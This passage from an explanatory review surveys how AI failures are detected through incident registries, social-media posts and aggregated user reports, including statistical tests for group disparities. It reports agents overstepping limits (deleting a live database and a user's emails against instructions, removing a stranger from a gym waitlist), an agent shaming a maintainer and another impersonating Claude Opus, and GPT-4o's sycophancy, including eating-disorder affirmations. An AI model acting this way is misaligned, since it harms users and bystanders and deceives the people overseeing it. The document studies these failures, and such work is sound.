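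They then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The comparison shows a gap in the testing, since an agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database this way, but it doesn't show how common such deletions are.

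Counts from the same catalogue can easily mislead. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Autonomy may be dangerous, but much of this difference comes from how people found the problems. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 were weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated or reported privately to the developer, almost always before anyone was hurt. Only 26 of the 59 records about autonomous agents were of that kind.

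A single source can also shift the results. Overall, 24% of the records involved real harm, but the figure rises to 31% without the records from one security researcher's website, which mostly publishes demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in what the registry includes. They decline to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, which limits how far that interest can distort the conclusions.

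### Matching reports automatically

Matching reports to existing incidents by hand becomes slow as submissions increase. Russo and colleagues tested whether software could suggest the matches. Their program represents the meaning of each report's title and text as a list of numbers, does the same for each incident, and ranks the incidents by how similar their lists are to the report's. An editor can then choose from the top of the ranking.

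On 475 test reports, the correct incident was among the program's first three suggestions 98.2% of the time. The figure fell to 77.2% with titles alone, and a standard keyword search reached 58.4%. Longer descriptions did slightly worse than short ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained the program on reports in order of arrival, and the figure ranged from 88.3% to 95.3%, which may be closer to what an editor would see in daily use.

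This would save work, but the program can only rank incidents that are already in the database. If a report describes something new, the program will still list the most similar old incidents, and a person has to recognise that none of them fits. The test did not measure how well people do this.

The program's task is also easier than finding a fault in a chatbot. Two stories about the bear repellent share a company, a town and a date. Fifty users who received the same bad medical advice would each describe a different event, with different symptoms and in different words, and their reports might share only the last line of the chatbot's answer. Software for that task would have to group the reports by the mistake while still counting each user's case as a separate incident.

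### Memory outside the companies

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that such databases are worth maintaining despite these limits, because the companies have better information but good reason not to share it. McGregor agrees that developers are in many ways best placed to catalogue failures, since they have the engineers and know how the system works, but a written record of harm is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for. Companies have had even more reason to avoid such records since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 further lawsuits waiting on the result.

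He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared collection, but after eight years he concedes that this has not happened in the way he expected. He now more modestly advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This might well make each product safer, but rivals would still have to discover the same faults for themselves, as the other airlines had to after United's near miss in 1974.

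The best argument for a public catalogue, even a patchy one, is that developers can learn from other companies' failures. A developer about to release a coding agent can read about the database that Replit's agent deleted, and the entry will still be available after news coverage ends. But the catalogue covers only incidents that became public. McGregor notes that many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled as reports of harm. Outsiders see those complaints only when users also publish them. Chatbot users often do, which later allowed researchers to gather transcripts of failures from X.

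## Chatbot failures found through public posts and complaints since 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had passed the company's tests. Users began complaining almost at once, mostly in public, and OpenAI then published two unusually frank accounts of its mistake. The episode is therefore a useful example of what public posts can and can't do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

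OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

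The new version did well on the standard evaluations before release. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025) that the users who got it liked it and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it followed the users' ratings despite the testers' doubts.

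Unlike collections of complaints, the A/B test had a denominator and a comparison group, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. Someone who hears that his business plan is brilliant will probably press thumbs-up, so this failure showed up in the ratings as a success. OpenAI had also used the same ratings to train the model.

The GPT‑4o update began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone by Friday. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began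 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback left part of the fault in place. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The complaints died down anyway. Users had been comparing the April version with the one they were used to, and people notice a sudden change much more readily than a fault that has been there for a month.

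OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Likes and reposts as a crude count

Dai and colleagues, who proposed aggregated individual reporting, conjecture that OpenAI acted so decisively because likes and reposts on X served as a crude form of aggregation. Likes and reposts help determine which posts other people see. Once complaints about flattery dominated the timeline, it was obvious that the behaviour affected many kinds of user and that they agreed it was bad.

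This plausibly explains what caught OpenAI's attention, although the company says it was also watching usage and other internal signals that weekend. Likes are much weaker evidence about the chatbot itself, because a person who likes a screenshot may never have encountered the failure themselves, and a post with 10,000 likes still describes one conversation.

A different strength of the April posts was that anyone with a ChatGPT account could check them. A reader who doubted the cereal story could type in another silly idea and post the answer. Many users tried out provocative prompts in this way, which Dai and colleagues describe as informal red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Such posts are good evidence of what the model would do when pushed, but poor evidence of how often it did so in ordinary use, because users rarely post the prompts that produce sensible replies.

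Dai and colleagues also point out that this kind of aggregation works only for failures that people share widely. Sycophancy spread because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or infuriating screenshots. A fault that affects only a few users, or takes three paragraphs to explain, is less likely to be shared.

Less popular posts can still be useful if someone counts them. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An observer could have spotted the change almost as it happened, but couldn't have worked out how many people were using ChatGPT this way, or whether the new model was the reason, without OpenAI's usage data.

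### Delusions in long conversations

A more serious failure affected people who used ChatGPT for company, and it took much longer to recognise. In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Reddit threads described severe crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged spiritual delusions. Many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them.

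In June 2025 *The New York Times* published an article by Kashmir Hill about such cases. ChatGPT had told one man, Mr Torres, that the world "was built to contain you", according to an excerpt in Longreads (2025). By November the newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them had gone to hospital and three had died.

Fifty cases cannot show that ChatGPT raised the number of such crises. The chatbot had 800 million weekly users by then, and some of them would have become delusional in any given month without it. But some of its answers were plainly wrong. It told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a mother that she could talk to spirits in another dimension.

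Hill has said that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that distressed users email her, and described her as "empathetic" and "grounded" (The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*). These referrals may have brought in cases she would otherwise have missed, but they also mean that her case total can't be used to compare ChatGPT with chatbots that didn't refer users to a reporter.

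OpenAI had the conversations, but its investigators searched them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. When the company examined a sample of conversations later in the year, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Many of them were presumably ill before they used ChatGPT, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people it harmed. But the figure suggests that the published cases could reveal little about the size of the problem.

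Some OpenAI staff had expected the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested an earlier model in about 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." User reports might have been more useful in this case for showing managers that an expected failure had occurred than for finding unexpected failures, which is the usual reason for recommending them.

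### Why the second failure took months to fix

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. In August, about five months after the first emails, it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. An October update was meant to recognise distress better. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

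Dai and colleagues give two reasons for the slower response. The problem was more complex, since there was no single update to withdraw, and Reddit was a weaker aggregator than X. Readers of a long personal story think about the person in it and can easily attribute what happened to that person's circumstances.

Many users also liked the harmful behaviour. After GPT-5 came out, people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October OpenAI's head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and customers can now choose a "friendly" personality. A company that only counted complaints that autumn might have concluded that the safer model was the faulty one.

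### Screenshots of agents breaking instructions

The most ambitious attempt to use public posts is *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction or hiding something from the user. Until then, most of the evidence had come from experiments, which critics had called contrived.

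The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model screened the results, with instructions to keep borderline posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, which required clear evidence in a transcript or screenshot and no equally plausible mundane explanation. They then merged posts about the same event.

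| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 |

The paper's summary describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the first screening was deliberately lenient, and fewer than one in 200 of the posts later scored 5.

In the only incident to score 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer described the episode publicly, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which had not explicitly called for such behavior. In another incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop. A third agent was asked to start Claude Opus, failed to do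 so, and pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours.

If even a few of these cases are genuine, agents sometimes deceive or disobey people in ordinary use. The matplotlib case is especially convincing because two people on opposite sides of the dispute supplied evidence. Most of the others rest on a screenshot, which a user can fake or crop. Links to shared chats are more reliable because the user can't edit the chat.

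It is less clear whether the behaviour should be called scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence may better explain the more harmful incidents, such as one in which a coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of student submissions. Some cases also rely on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

### How reliable is the count?

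To test the scoring, the researchers compared two experts' ratings of 52 posts with those of nine language models. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their average rating. That is a good result, though the comparison slightly favors the model because averaging removes some of the experts' individual quirks.

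A test of 52 posts is too small to show how many of the 895 incidents counted before merging are mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly gives a 5 to one irrelevant post in every 400. A test of 52 posts would rarely reveal this, but across 183,420 posts it would produce about 460 false incidents, more than half of the 895. The true error rate may be much lower, but the total depends heavily on borderline cases, since 516 of the 698 incidents left after merging scored exactly 5.

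Merging posts about the same incident was also difficult. The emails story alone made up 112 of the 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar descriptions, then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar. This wrongly combined six separate incidents in which Claude had deleted different users' data, and the researchers later separated them by hand.

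They seem to have overcorrected in one case by counting five posts about Replit as five incidents. By the paper's description, one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up about a codebase that Replit's agent had wiped, and a third was a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one from July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors make little difference to the total of 698, but they show that the count uses the dates of posts, which may appear months after the event.

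### Does the fivefold rise mean more failures?

The study's best-known result is that incidents rose 4.9-fold between its first and last months. The researchers compared this with the growth in two broader groups of posts:

| | October 12 to November 12, 2025 | February 9 to March 12, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
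| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The comparison works much like the proportional reporting ratio for drugs. If X had simply become busier, or if more people were complaining about AI, all three rows should have grown at a similar rate. Their growth rates differed by far too much to be chance. In a statistical model that adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, incidents still increased by roughly 27% a month, compared with about 47% before the adjustment.

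That rules out a general increase in posting about AI, but not a change in the habits of people who have just watched an agent misbehave. They may have become more likely to take a screenshot, or to include enough of it to score a 5. Widely shared stories can have this effect, and both the matplotlib dispute and the deleted emails fell in the last month. Merging removes the 112 posts about the emails, but not posts by other users who read them and then recognised similar behaviour in their own agents.

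Use of agents was growing too. Between November and March, companies released at least eight new models or agent systems, including OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind several of the incidents. If people used agents 2.45 times as much and became twice as likely to post about a failure, reported incidents would rise 4.9-fold even if agents failed at the same rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that more use, more capable models, different reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave could each explain the rise, and that their method cannot separate these explanations. Developers could at least supply the number of agent sessions.

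The sample is also narrow. People who post about AI on X are disproportionately technology professionals, which is why coding agents feature so heavily, and many professionals can't publish their employer's transcripts. The scoring instructions narrow the sample further by having the model penalise ordinary factual errors and posts by users who seem paranoid or conspiratorial. These rules are sensible for a study of scheming, but they would exclude most cases of delusion and nearly all bad medical advice. A study of either would need its own search terms and scoring rules, probably with doctors to check them.

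### Counts since March 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). If the method has not changed, June must have had far fewer incidents than the 319 in the month to March 12, even though people were presumably using agents more by June. The count has therefore not risen steadily since the spring, and a doubling in one month may result as much from a new release or a popular story as from the agents themselves.

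Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases for the year, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory says that most did no significant harm, but that a growing proportion involve severe deception or disobedience. That trend would be more informative than the total if the scoring has stayed the same, though people also most want to post dramatic cases.

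In a recent incident at an Australian gym, a member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that the member could have the place. It did this without the member's knowledge, and later apologised but could not put the other person back. The incident is on record because the member found out. The person who lost the place had no transcript to post and may never have known that an AI agent was involved.

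## Statistical methods for reports about one AI system

Aggregated individual reporting (AIR) collects reports about a single AI system, whereas posts on X cover hundreds of products and favour failures that make good screenshots. As Dai and colleagues define it, an AIR scheme must collect reports, analyse them together over time, and commit its administrator to act on some of the possible findings, for example by withdrawing a model version, warning staff or preparing a lawsuit.

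People who aren't users can also submit reports. A patient can report an error in a note that her doctor's software wrote, and a loan applicant can complain about an algorithm he never saw. VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, meets the definition because officials watch for unusual numbers of reports about each vaccine and investigate them. The AI Incident Database does not meet it because its entries concern many systems. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues, also abbreviated AIR, does not meet it either.

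Two projects come close to detecting failures in a single system from user reports. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. FairFare gathers data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, and its statistics have led to legislation. But both projects measured something their organisers had chosen in advance, and YouTube never said whether it changed its algorithm in response to Mozilla's findings.

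### Reporting flaws one at a time

A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can demonstrate the flaw with a single report, and the developer can try to fix it. Her difficulty is getting the demonstration to the right people, especially if the same prompt works on several companies' models.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing channels for reports about AI systems. Only three allowed anonymity. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name to identify the system. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

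FLARE-AI, which researchers built with advice from 49 experts, lets someone describe a flaw once and send the report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. It requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields. Early questions ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine which later questions appear. The demonstration version that opened on July 1, 2026 could initially deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

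FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which is sensible for security because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But it also means nobody running the tool can notice when fifty people report the same bad advice. The standard format may help recipients who choose to look for such patterns. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier proposal for flaw disclosure, published by Longpre and others in 2025. They think an AIR scheme should probably reuse much of that proposal, but add aggregation and a commitment to act.

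A company can investigate each report individually and also look for patterns across the same reports. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe, an AI tool for medical records, sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), staff linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome, such as a fix, a request for more information or an explanation that the software was working as designed. They also grouped the comments to look for recurring failures. People can do this by reading when there are 107 comments, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users would need statistics.

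### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

Reports can reveal that a system harms some people more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a test for this. The administrator lists groups of interest, such as women over 65 or customers who write to a bank's chatbot in Spanish. For each group, the test compares its share of the reports with its share of the users. It raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where the administrator chooses β.

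Unlike disproportionality analysis, this test uses information about users, though it needs only each group's share and not the total.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 40% of reports. Its members then send four times as many reports per person as the average user. There are only two possible reasons: they suffer more harm per person, or they send more reports for each harm. In symbols,

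share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number, and it includes mistaken reports. If the left side is at least β, and relative reporting is at most *b*, then

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

For example, suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm (*b* = 1.25). A group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users (β = 1.75) then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. If *b* is as large as β, the bound falls to 1, and the reports don't show that the group suffers more harm than average.

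This test will not flag a fault that affects everyone equally, however many people complain. It would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, since users had much the same experience whatever their age or language.

### Why the test works like a bet

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator wants to know about a problem as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. Repeating it after every report adds another chance of a false alarm, and with enough looks a false alarm becomes almost certain. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. With 20 looks at the data, uncorrected methods gave false positives in 13 to 15% of the trials.

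Dai and colleagues favour a method that avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group in question. The odds make the bet fair if the group's share of reports is β times its share of users, and unfavourable if its share of reports is smaller. If the gambler still becomes rich, that is good evidence that the group's share of reports is larger than β times its share of users.

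Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(*x* − βμ)

where μ is the group's share of users, *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the stake, a number between 0 and 1. It is easier to add than to multiply, so the test keeps a running total of the logarithms:

new evidence = old evidence + ln[1 + λ(*x* − βμ)]

A theorem called Ville's inequality says that in a fair or unfavourable game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 1/α dollars is at most α. "Ever" is the important word, because it lets the administrator look after each report without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond α. Testing several groups does increase the risk, so the method divides α by the number of groups. The alarm therefore sounds when the evidence for any group reaches

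ln(number of groups / α)

Here is an invented case. A bank tests 20 groups of chatbot users with β = 2 and α = 0.05. Spanish speakers make up 10% of users and send 40% of reports. The bet is fair at a share of 20%, and the bank fixes the stake at 1. Each report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the money by 1.8 and adds 0.588 to the evidence. Each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8 and subtracts 0.223. On average, a report adds

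0.4 × 0.588 − 0.6 × 0.223 ≈ 0.10

The threshold is ln(20/0.05) ≈ 5.99, so the alarm comes after about 59 reports. If Spanish speakers sent exactly 20% of reports, the evidence would fall by about 0.06 per report.

Monitoring 2,000 groups instead of 20 would raise the number of reports needed to trigger the alarm by only about 46. Group size has a much larger effect. If Spanish speakers made up 1% of users and sent 4% of reports, detecting the same fourfold excess would take about 760 reports.

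The size of the stake also matters. If Spanish speakers sent 25% of reports, their share would exceed the 20% limit, but a gambler who always staked 1 would slowly lose money. The best fixed stake would be about 0.31, and even with that stake the alarm would take roughly 810 reports. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the researchers' method adjusts it after each report, using only the reports already received.

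A test that allows researchers to look at the data at any time can miss effects that a test with scheduled looks would detect. In simulations by Sokolova and Sokolov, a betting test detected an effective treatment 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a conventional method designed for 20 scheduled looks. The betting test did better when the simulated researchers looked continuously, which is closer to how a reporting scheme would operate.

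### Replaying the vaccine reports of 2021

COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Dai and colleagues asked how soon their test would have identified this group. They ran the test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports had arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set α to 0.1.

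With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. Even with β = 3, it needed only 80 reports and flagged them on April 5. With β = 2, it flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, around the time regulators authorised the vaccine for ages 12 to 15. A simpler test that counted each group's reports flagged the young men on February 22, after 34 reports, but it limits false alarms only approximately. The strict version of that test needed 69 reports.

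The order of the reports had some effect on how soon the betting test found a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test found a group by the 100th report in about 80 of the shuffles. Even with a delay of a few dozen reports, the test would still have been ahead of the studies that singled out young men, which came later in 2021 and in 2022.

However, someone first had to suspect myocarditis. The researchers searched for that word because they already knew it was the side effect to look for, and they suggest that an administrator in early 2021 could have taken the idea from doctors' published case reports. Searching for a thousand possible side effects in all 29 groups would raise the threshold from 5.7 to 12.6, so if the evidence grew at the same rate, it would take a little more than twice as many reports to trigger the alarm. That would be manageable, but a wider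 search would also flag many groups for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. For example, reports of heart attacks would come mostly from old people after any injection.

The test does not correct for this because it compares reports with vaccinations, not with each group's background rate. The researchers chose β = 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. If that assumption holds, a flag implies that some of the group's reports describe real myocarditis, though something other than the vaccine may have caused it. Medical investigators would have to determine the cause, as they did for the rotavirus vaccine.

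It would also be unwise to calculate how common the harm is from a flag. In the researchers' example with β = 1.5, half the members of a flagged group have suffered harm. This assumes that harmed members are only twice as likely to report as the average person, and that the rest report at the average rate. If harmed members were a thousand times as likely to report as the average person, the same flag would imply harm to at least 0.05% of the group.

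### The mortgage experiment

Vaccine reports cannot be used to check whether the test finds the right groups when people report for bad reasons, because nobody has a complete list of the harms. Mortgage records allow this check because American lenders must disclose their decisions, and journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in 2019 loan approvals among applicants in similar financial positions.

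Dai and colleagues used loan applications made to three of the largest lenders and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and invented three reporting patterns. In the most favourable one, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those who were struggling. In another, everyone who was refused complained. In the least favourable, struggling applicants were the most likely to complain, so most reports did not describe a harm.

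The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings. The true relative risk is for the first group the test flagged.

| Who complained most | Reports before alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
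| Struggling applicants | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test performed better here than its mathematical guarantee. When everyone refused a loan complained, one group sent 2.3 times the average number of reports per real harm. With β = 1.2, the guaranteed relative risk is then only 1.2/2.3, or about 0.5, so the test could not guarantee that a flagged group suffered more harm than average. Yet the groups it flagged were typically suffering 65% more harm than average. This is encouraging, but the large disparities in these data may partly explain it. The quicker, approximate test was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and struggling applicants complaining most, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

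When β was increased from 1.2 to 1.8, the betting test took 11 to 26 times as long to raise a flag. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and increasing it, which the method permits without extra risk of a false alarm. The administrator can use an early flag at a low β to decide where to look, and a later flag at a higher β is a better reason to act.

### Grouping free-text comments about an AI scribe

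The betting test uses only the groups a reporter belongs to. It can't discover that a chatbot gives wrong doses unless someone has already made "wrong dose" a category. The hospital study of AI scribes by Dai and colleagues instead started with 467 free-text comments and no list of expected faults.

The researchers used software that groups comments with similar meanings. The first attempt worked badly. Praise, fragments such as "Hi" and requests for new features formed groups of their own, and the software left 148 comments ungrouped even though they clearly included safety problems. The researchers read through the groups, removed 77 comments that were not about safety and ran the software again. The remaining 390 fell into eight clearer groups:

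| Subject | Comments | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Wrong drug name, dose or instructions |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms or clinic telephone number |
| Wording | 61 | Misspelt names, wrong pronouns |
| Long discussions | 59 | Missing risks and benefits of surgery |
| Mistaken identity | 37 | Relative's words attributed to the patient |
| Formatting | 34 | Examination findings in the wrong section |
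| Assessment and plan | 32 | Missing or disorganised information |
| History and plan | 28 | Missing diagnoses, or problems nobody had discussed |

GPT-4o then summarised each group reasonably well, but its summary was less well organised when it received all the unsorted comments at once. People still had to decide which of the eight groups concerned safety, and some arguably don't.

To reduce the influence of frequent reporters such as the sleep specialist, the researchers tried keeping at most ten comments per physician. The limit affected only five physicians but cut the comments in the final groups from 390 to 101, so those five had evidently written most of the original 390. A sleep medicine group still appeared, which is not very surprising because the researchers kept the ten comments closest to each physician's average, and a sleep specialist's most typical comments are about sleep.

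A survey that collected 428 free-text responses from 279 physicians gave a broader picture than the comments within the app. Some responses described invented diagnoses and examination findings, while others said that the scribes made fewer mistakes than a doctor typing during a conversation. The in-app comments also included some praise, but users have a much stronger reason to write when they find an error. Those comments alone would therefore have made the software look worse than many users thought it was.

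An audit can supply the missing failure rate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to check the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. If the hospital's scribe failed as often, the hospital's physicians reported at most about 3% of the faulty notes, because they commented on only 0.93% of consultations.

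Even this figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Reviewers counted between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes as faulty, depending on how strict they were. But the audit also found many failures in medication and allergy information, which supports the physicians' comments on the most important point. The two methods work well together because the comments cost almost nothing to collect and can show which part of the note an expensive audit should examine.

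### Shares of users and shares of use

The betting test assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of users. For the vaccine replay, the researchers had national vaccination figures by age and by sex, but not by both together. They multiplied the two shares, which assumes that men made up the same proportion of vaccinated people at every age.

A chatbot company usually knows a user's language and country but often doesn't know their race or state of health. An outside body may know none of these. Errors in the assumed share of users in each group directly cause errors in the result. If the bank assumes that 10% of its users speak Spanish when 15% do, a test it sets to β = 2 actually uses β = 1.33.

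The comparison also depends on whether the share is of customers or of conversations. If Spanish speakers made up 10% of the bank's customers but held 40% of the conversations, they would send 40% of the reports even if the chatbot served everyone equally well. The bank could avoid mistaking heavier use for worse service by using shares of conversations, or of conversations on the relevant subject.

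### Reporting habits

The assumption about *b* is harder to check, because the administrator has to guess how much reporting differs between groups or find out some other way. If it differed threefold, as it did between neighbourhoods in the study of city complaints, a β of 2 would be too low to support any conclusion about harm.

One person who files many reports can produce much larger differences. Suppose ten of the hospital's 470 physicians were sleep specialists. They would be about 2% of users, but the sleep medicine group's 67 comments were 14% of the total. The test would flag sleep specialists with almost any reasonable β, mainly because one of them wrote many comments. Counting each person once would help, but it would also discard real failures when one person reports several.

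A group's reporting habits can also change, for instance when a news story about its experience prompts members to complain. The basic version of the test treats every report as an independent draw from the same mixture of people. The researchers say they can relax this assumption, but a group that became more willing to report would still look like one suffering more harm.

The complaint form can affect who reports and what they say. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with eBay, examined 32 AI products that ask users for feedback. It describes forms that were hard to find, used unclear terms and gave users little reason to respond. It also cites a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, which concluded that their design encourages quick judgements of performance and discourages users from discussing problems together.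 Redesigning such a form could bring in better reports, but the administrator should probably restart the test afterwards, since the new reporters may differ from the old ones.

### False and coordinated reports

The betting test limits false alarms due to chance, but it does not protect against people who lie. In the bank example, with the stake fixed at 1, eleven reports in a row from supposed Spanish speakers would set off the alarm. Later on, a campaign would have to be larger. If Spanish speakers sent 10% of the genuine reports, fakes in their name would have to make up slightly more than a ninth of all reports to push their share above 20%. A campaign could also hide a real problem. If Spanish speakers sent 40% of the genuine reports, adding as many fakes from other groups as there were genuine reports would halve their share and stop the evidence from growing.

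Such a flood has happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025 (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. The bureau blames credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that submit complaints on people's behalf, and now says it cannot treat the data as a reliable reflection of the market. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that three of every five from 2025 matched another word for word.

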